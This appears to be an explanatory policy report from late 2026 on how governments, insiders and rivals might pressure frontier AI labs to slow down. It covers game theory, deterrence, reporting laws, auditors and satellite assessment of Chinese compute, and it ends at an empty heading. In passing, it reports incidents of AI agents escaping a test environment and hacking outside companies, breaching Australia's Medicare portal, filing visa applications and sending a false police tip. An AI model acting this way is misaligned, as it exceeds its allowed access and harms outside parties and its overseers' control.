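# How AI labs could be pressured to slow or stop frontier development

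## What does it take to make an AI lab slow down?

A frontier lab is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Campaigners have urged these labs to slow down for years, mostly because they think safety methods lag behind what the models can do, and during 2026 some lab leaders began to argue for it too. But slowing is hard because a lab earns money from being ahead, its rivals are close behind, and outsiders can't see much of its work.

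A lab makes a new model in a training run. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Later stages train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training takes compute, the processing power usually measured in chips or total operations. Inference, which means running a finished model for customers or the lab's own staff, also takes compute. A growing share of the staff's use goes to automated AI research, in which AI systems help design, test and train their successors. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

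Compute gives outsiders leverage over AI labs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that frontier research, training and inference all require large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. But labs can move chips between these activities, so limiting one may only shift effort to another.

### Four things a lab can slow

The mildest step is to delay releasing a finished model to customers, which guards against misuse by the public but leaves the lab's own researchers free to work with it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic did this in 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

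A lab can also delay a training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause model training after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into outside companies.

Limits on internal use affect automated research more directly. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also held back full internal deployment of one frontier model pending more tests.

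Stopping capability research altogether is a far bigger step. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes enforcing a stop by requiring labs to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. The group concedes that even then, human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, and that labs might stockpile training data for later.

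### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated aims were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

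*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's modelled estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to its January run will postpone dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. The effect is this small because Anthropic delayed one run and kept its research going. During the six weeks, its researchers can continue small experiments, helped by the models they already have, and use what they learn to improve the recipe for the big run.

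Amodei acknowledged part of this in a footnote, writing that smaller-scale research continues and will let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". That is hard to reconcile with the estimate, since losing only two or three days out of 42 would mean making up around 95% of the time. Some of the gap may be because Amodei seems to have been thinking of the next model, while Lifland was asking about capabilities that may take further rounds of research to reach. Lifland also thinks the modelling slightly understates the delay, and the estimate comes from one group's model.

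A different model of progress supports the same conclusion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of task a model can manage, to growth in the total compute spent on experiments and training. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon, but a six-week wait for a single run would barely change either. The model assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, which is contested. Limits on pretraining have a similar weakness even when every lab adopts them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on how well models predict text, but he lists advances outside pretraining among the difficulties, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026).

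The 14-day rule on internal use may matter more than the training delay, though it looks smaller. Lifland projects that if Anthropic followed the rule throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effects add up because the rule applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are no longer than this because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), by the mathematician Häggström, compares the offer to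 slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The six weeks still had some value, because better security makes the weights harder to steal regardless of when dangerous capabilities arrive. But a delayed run is weak evidence that capabilities were delayed, and an outsider can't easily tell what a lab gave up. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway.

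### Why a lab may not slow alone

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, which acknowledged that competition keeps any one lab from easing off by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation with a standard model from game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow or to race, and score the outcomes like this (the numbers are only illustrative, with Lab A's score first):

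| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed.

A lab that worries about safety may still have reason to keep going. Another commenter on the same post, RogerDearnaley, used rough numbers to argue that if you think things have an 80% chance of going well in your hands and 60% in anyone else's, dropping out is a bad bet. Anthropic's position in June 2026 was that a pause would need the other leading labs to join and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.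 The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. The dilemma makes such offers hard to interpret, because a lab that expects the others to refuse can make one without expecting to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about one-off decisions by single companies, and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

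### When the prisoner's dilemma misleads

The table assumes that racing alone is the best outcome a lab can get, but a lab that seriously fears an accident may disagree. Carlsmith imagines two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes, in which case the world that follows is a compromise between your preferred order and theirs. Put a value of 1 on a world run your way, 0 on extinction and *m* on the compromise. Rushing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5, and holding back together is worth 0.9 × *m*. If the rival holds back, then, holding back is the better choice for you as long as *m* is above about 0.56. If the rival rushes, rushing is still the better choice.

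*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is what game theorists call a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, in which both sides slow down or both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a government that assumes the worst may help cause the race it fears.

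All this depends on both sides believing in the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Over a whole race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 each. Two who always play unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − *r*) each, where *r* is the chance that the risk they have built up wipes out their winnings. The totals are equal when *r* is about 13%. Below that, both players do better by racing, so there is no dilemma. A lab whose leaders put the risk at 2% may not want a joint slowdown even if everyone were guaranteed to keep to it.

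The table also treats the race as a single choice, but labs deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each lab slows for as long as the other does, and races for good once the other cheats. Let *d* be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with this one. Slowing forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while cheating now brings 4 once and then 1 a round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). With the scores above, slowing is worth more if *d* is above one third. That threshold is fairly low, but the argument assumes the labs can see each other cheat. It also fails if one lab thinks the next model might settle the race permanently, because then there is no next round to protect.

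A lab well ahead of its rivals can also slow down to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this only for as long as the lead lasts. Amodei puts the lead at a few months among American labs and six to twelve months against China, whereas Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years.

### Threats, and when they work

When labs won't slow down by themselves, others can try to change their incentives through deterrence or compellence. Deterrence means dissuading someone from an act by making them expect it to fail or leave them worse off, such as by warning a lab not to train a model above a certain level. Compellence means pressing someone to stop or undo what they are already doing, such as a training run they started last month. Compellence is usually harder, because the lab has already spent the money and has to back down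 in public. Either can work through denial, which makes the act fail (for example, by cutting off the lab's chips), or through punishment, which harms the lab even if the act succeeds.

For punishment, the basic condition is

p × q × C > G

where p is the chance that someone detects the forbidden activity, q the chance of a response once they do, C the cost of that response to the lab, and G what the lab gains by going on instead of slowing. Take G = 10, C = 30 and p = 0.5. If the lab thinks there is a 0.4 chance of a response, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = 6, and it carries on. Raise q to 0.8 and the expected cost is 12, so it stops. The break-even point is a q of two thirds.

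A lab acts on its own estimate of each number, so a government that fully intends to act won't sway the lab if nobody there believes it. Denial changes the other side of the inequality by reducing the lab's expected gain, G. If cutting off chips halves G to 5, the threat that failed at 6 now succeeds. A common rule for all labs also reduces G, since much of what a lab gains by racing is its advantage over the others. In the table above, racing is worth one extra point whatever the rival does, so an expected penalty of more than one point for racing makes slowing the better choice for both labs.

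The punishment must also depend on what the lab does. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly accusing a lab that has stopped, stopping only lowers the lab's chance of being accused from 0.5 to 0.1. With q at 0.8, stopping reduces the expected punishment by 0.4 × 0.8 × 30 = 9.6, which is again too little to make the lab stop.

Making C enormous may not fix a weak threat, because raising C tends to lower q. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI. The leaders of a top lab know that a government threatening to close it is also threatening a good deal of its own economy.

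### Who can press

| Who | Detection (p) | Response (q) | Cost (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Inspections, required reports | Laws that fix the response in advance | Fines, orders to stop |
| Rival states | Espionage | Declared red lines | Sabotage, trade measures |
| Insiders | Disclosure | Evidence that officials can't easily ignore | Resignations, refusal to work |
| Customers and investors | Audits as a condition of a contract | Commitments to leave if a lab breaks its promises | Lost sales, dearer capital |
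| The public | Little | Votes and protest | Damage to reputation, opposition to data centres |

Only the home government has strong means in all three columns. Rival states can threaten to make C very large. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, relies on that threat. But rivals have to find the project first and then be willing to risk a conflict over it. Insiders, by contrast, may know exactly what a lab is doing, but raising p to near certainty achieves little if q is close to zero. The public mostly affects q, by making it riskier for politicians to do nothing.

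Investors could punish a lab for slowing down rather than for racing. But on the day Anthropic announced its delay, eleven days after its stock market debut, its shares closed up 15.9%. Although this was only one day's trading and the rise may have had other causes, it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish caution.

Rewards for restraint can also lower G. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says this almost always made those companies more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a lab racing to stay ahead for this purpose draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence as well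 as the race over safety practices.

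## What can a government see inside an AI lab?

Any threat to punish a lab depends on someone noticing what it does. Officials learn about frontier AI mostly from the labs, which share information voluntarily or because a law requires it. Most of the leading labs are American, and the US federal government has relied almost entirely on what they volunteer. The laws that require reporting come from a few US states and the European Union.

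### Early access to new models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests models that labs submit to it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024, when the office was called the US AI Safety Institute. Participation is voluntary, and the government mostly sees finished or nearly finished models. It does not see the research behind them or the labs' plans for the next ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly, arguing that policymakers are "poorly equipped" to measure how fast AI is changing.

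President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the government another way to see inside AI labs, through the National Security Agency (NSA). The order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

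The order's text sets the review window earlier than *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) suggests in describing it as a review before public release. The difference matters for a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company announced in April and was still sharing only with selected partners in June. A review thirty days before public release would have come long after those partners had the model.

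The order covers only hacking. A model that was unusually good at AI research or at designing biological viruses, but ordinary at breaking into computers, wouldn't qualify. This gap may be small in practice, since strong models tend to be strong at many things. The bigger weakness is that a lab can decline to take part. Under its own terms, the order can't be used to create any compulsory licence, and the White House said on the day it was issued that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

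Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract, and a dispute like that gives a lab a reason to show the government less.

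### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (SpaceX in later reports). Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but their companies didn't sign.

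The text is about a page long and has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also makes sure its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
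4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers provides any information to the US government. The accord also creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The agreement also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials and agreed some. By 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the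 3 December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It adds a little, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a lab has hired an auditor. But the companies haven't agreed when the auditor must finish, so a lab could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

The fourth layer may be the most useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, people inside the lab foresaw the problem, but their warnings went no further than the executives. An auditor who reports to independent directors can get such warnings past the executives, though this helps only if the directors act.

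Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs the government and others to take part. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is meant to follow this up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has no statutory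 authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it can't itself demand a document from a lab.

The force took its first "action" before it had formally met. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The force's leaders then told all AI companies that they wouldn't tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They didn't say what would happen to a company that ignored them.

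On 15 October 2026, the White House's AI task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day term (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The term ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

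The most relevant part of the force's work is a reporting system for labs, which Michael is to build. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a source of early warnings about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. The system would cover many more kinds of incidents than the state laws do, but without a statute requiring reports, labs would still decide what to send. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on the accord. The force's most concrete result so far is the December deadlines.

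Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

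### What the law makes labs report

| Law | In force | Main coverage | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties falling on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
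| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue line | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

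All three make labs disclose how they manage serious risks, and the two state laws require them to publish a safety framework. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require a yearly independent audit of each large developer, which no other state does, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

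US state fines are unlikely to matter much to a big lab. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the leading labs earn far more than that. The EU's fines, at 3% of revenue, are more likely to matter.

A bigger problem is that California's law counts a model as frontier only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models appear to fall outside the law's definition. Anthropic still has to publish a framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it only has to report incidents involving frontier models. The threshold was a reasonable proxy for capability when legislators chose it, but better algorithms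 have made it a poor one. The law requires a state department to review its definitions every year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and covers many more models.

California also defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that plenty of alarming behaviour doesn't count as one. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

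The EU's AI Act lets officials see more. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. But the Act covers models on the European market, and it exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market.

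Even the legislators who sponsored the state laws don't think disclosure is enough. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) urged the labs to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, one that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### How the channels worked in real incidents

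In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went into spam and did little harm. But two months passed before Anthropic detected it and the police heard about it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

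California's law was already in force in both cases, but it probably wouldn't have helped. Nobody died or was hurt, so neither case looks like a critical safety incident. Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models, may well also fall below the compute threshold. Reports under the law go to a state emergency office, which is of limited use to officials in Canberra or a police department in Pennsylvania. The 15-day deadline starts only when the lab discovers the incident, so if nobody at the lab notices for two months, neither that deadline nor a 72-hour one would shorten the delay.

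It helps to split up the chance that a government finds out, which was *p* in the deterrence condition. For a government that relies on reports from the lab,

p = a × b × c

where *a* is the chance that the lab notices, *b* the chance that a rule covers what it noticed, and *c* the chance that it then reports honestly. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Then *p* is only 0.27. With the earlier figures of a 0.8 chance of a response and a cost of 30, the lab expects to lose about 6.5, which is less than the 10 it gains by carrying on. Perfect honesty would raise that only to 7.2. Widening the rule to cover everything the lab notices would raise it to about 13, which is enough. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that legislators who care about detection should spend less effort on shortening deadlines and more on what counts as an incident.

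However, *a* depends partly on how hard the lab looks. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so disclosure was slow, but California's law probably required few of these reports, if any. A government that punished every incident a lab reported would give labs a reason to stop searching their logs. It makes more sense to punish labs for failing to look for incidents or report them, which is roughly what the Super Intelligence Force threatened to do.

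### Models used only inside the company

Most of these channels start working when a lab is about to release a model or when something goes wrong outside the lab. The biggest gap is a powerful model that the lab uses only internally. Its staff can use it to automate AI research, the use most likely to speed up everything else, and there may be no release to review and no outside victim to complain.

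Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect customers, but rules that apply only when a model is released would not cover the strongest models. The government could therefore know less about a lab that delays a release for safety than about one that releases on schedule.

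IFP warns that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power, and perhaps power in cyber operations, in one company. It also found the public evidence on automated research limited and mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

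METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* then used the company's internal data to reach the estimate of roughly doubled progress on well-specified tasks. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. So an outsider with access found acceleration that the company had understated and that public benchmarks hadn't shown two months earlier, although the benchmarks measured different things.

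Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A government official who reads the published version can see METR's conclusion but has to take the strongest part of its argument on trust. METR also saw the data only with Anthropic's permission and has no right to further access.

California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This is probably the most useful compulsory disclosure in the United States for seeing inside a lab. But the lab makes the assessment and writes the summary itself, and three months is a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. IFP recommends a federal law requiring labs to be open about how they manage the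 risks of automated research in particular.

Securities law also gives governments useful information about AI labs, though this is largely accidental. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and according to Basu, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had reached its own policy threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing, so it has no equivalent prospectus to publish.

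### Auditors inside the lab

An embedded auditor is an outside inspector with employee-level access to a lab's systems and staff. METR's visit to Anthropic was a limited, one-off version of this. A permanent auditor could read the plans for a training run before it starts, sit in on the meeting where managers decide whether to use a new model internally, and ask an engineer about a strange entry in the logs. The auditor could also help check how the lab divides its compute, a check that any slowdown order would depend on.

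The main advantage of an auditor is that the government would no longer rely on the lab to notice and report everything. Suppose an auditor has a 40% chance of catching something independently of the lab's own reports. The chance of detection then rises from the earlier 0.27 to 1 − (0.73 × 0.6), or about 0.56, and the lab's expected loss rises from 6.5 to about 13.5. The gain is smaller if the auditor depends on the same logs and alerts as the lab's staff, because both will tend to miss the same things.

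Labs object that auditors would see their trade secrets. This concern is valid, and the METR redactions suggest it isn't only commercial, since a leaked training method could speed up every rival and make the race worse. But the objection is mostly about who gets to read the findings. An auditor can examine everything on the lab's premises, publish conclusions and give the detailed evidence to a few cleared officials. The drawback is that the public would have to trust those officials. Auditors who later join a competitor are a harder problem, which would probably require a long ban on such moves.

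Giving auditors access could also weaken security, because every extra person with access is another target for spies who want a model's weights. This added risk looks modest, since the leading labs already have large staffs and an auditor can do the job without being able to copy the weights. The records auditors collect are more of a concern, because an agency that held detailed evidence from all the leading labs would be a very attractive place to break into.

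The most serious objection is capture. An auditor who depends on the lab for fees, or hopes to work there one day, may overlook problems. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI labs, which are much harder to measure than smokestacks. But the experiment is good evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor, and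 under the White House accord each lab hires its own.

Having the government employ the auditors would fix the problem with fees but create a different danger. Londoño's concern about the NSA applies more strongly to an official who works inside a company the president dislikes and can read its email. One of IFP's tests for any new policy is that it shouldn't create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. A body that assigns auditors and pays them from a levy on all the labs would be safer than either arrangement, especially if it rotated them among labs. American nuclear regulators do something similar, limiting how long their resident inspectors can stay at any one power plant.

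The timing of audits may matter as much as their design. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by then, though a simple METR forecast doesn't have more than 99% of AI research tasks automated until 2032. The accord's auditors should be in place well before 2028, but nobody has yet said what they will be allowed to see.

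## Can intelligence agencies detect and assess a dangerous project?

Auditors and reporting laws only work on labs that a government has legal authority over. A foreign lab doesn't have to report to the US government, and a lab that does report can leave out a project it wants to hide. Officials then depend on intelligence agencies, which have to work out what is happening inside a building from what they can observe outside it or learn from someone who has been inside.

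### How analysts reach a judgement

An assessment starts when a policymaker asks a question, such as whether a rival state is secretly training a model above some limit. Collectors gather material from several kinds of source, and analysts interpret it.

| Source | What it can show about an AI project | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, dates of construction | What the chips are computing |
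| Power use | Rough size of the site, and whether it is running | Whether the load is AI at all |
| Chip purchases | How many chips an owner has, and of what kind | Where smuggled or resold chips went |
| Intercepted communications | Plans, deadlines, arguments among staff | Anything people discuss only in person |
| Human sources | Purpose, methods, results | Whether the source is honest and well placed |

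Most signs fit more than one explanation. A large new data centre with heavy cooling could be a commercial cloud, an openly declared training site or a secret project. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described a method for handling this, which he called analysis of competing hypotheses, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list every explanation they can think of and look for evidence against each one, so that they don't just collect support for their first idea. Heavy cooling barely helps here because all three kinds of site would need it. A power load that stays flat day and night for weeks is more useful because it counts against a commercial cloud, where demand drops while customers sleep, though an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work.

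Analysis of competing hypotheses is a well-known method, but its benefits are not well established. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to use it or not on a test problem. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

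A finished assessment should say how probable something is and, separately, how good the evidence is. In American usage, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence describes the sources and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts can be quite good at estimating probabilities. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them very accurate, though the analysts tended to be less sure than they should have been. But forecasting events is a different task from finding something a state has hidden.

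### What the roofs at Horinger reveal

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn about the site from satellite images. Epoch AI, which Cottier and Bye work with, bought commercial images and counted the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for about 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment.

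The images also give clues about which buildings are running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, records a crane over Building 4 in March 2026 and no vapour above its cooling towers. By 12 May, cars were parked outside and some of the fans were turning, which left coloured smears in the image. By August, three of the four buildings seemed to be running, drawing about 170 MW.

The chips are not visible in any image, so Epoch inferred their number from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. It arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they have roughly the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide, but it is narrow enough to show that the capacity is far below that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in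 Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The central estimate is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the top of the range is about 12%.

The images can't show what Huawei's customers do with the chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the whole site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about five weeks. The site would look much the same from above if it spent those weeks answering chatbot questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that Washington can't know how China as a whole uses its chips without something like customer records.

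Horinger was also an easy target because its construction began with an official ceremony, Huawei published documents about the servers, and the local government announced when a building was complete. Outsiders disagree widely about China's data-centre capacity even when nobody is hiding it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of the country's total capacity differed by a factor of 15. Its own total, added up from more than 1,000 facilities, was over 24 gigawatts.

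### Finding a site that somebody has hidden

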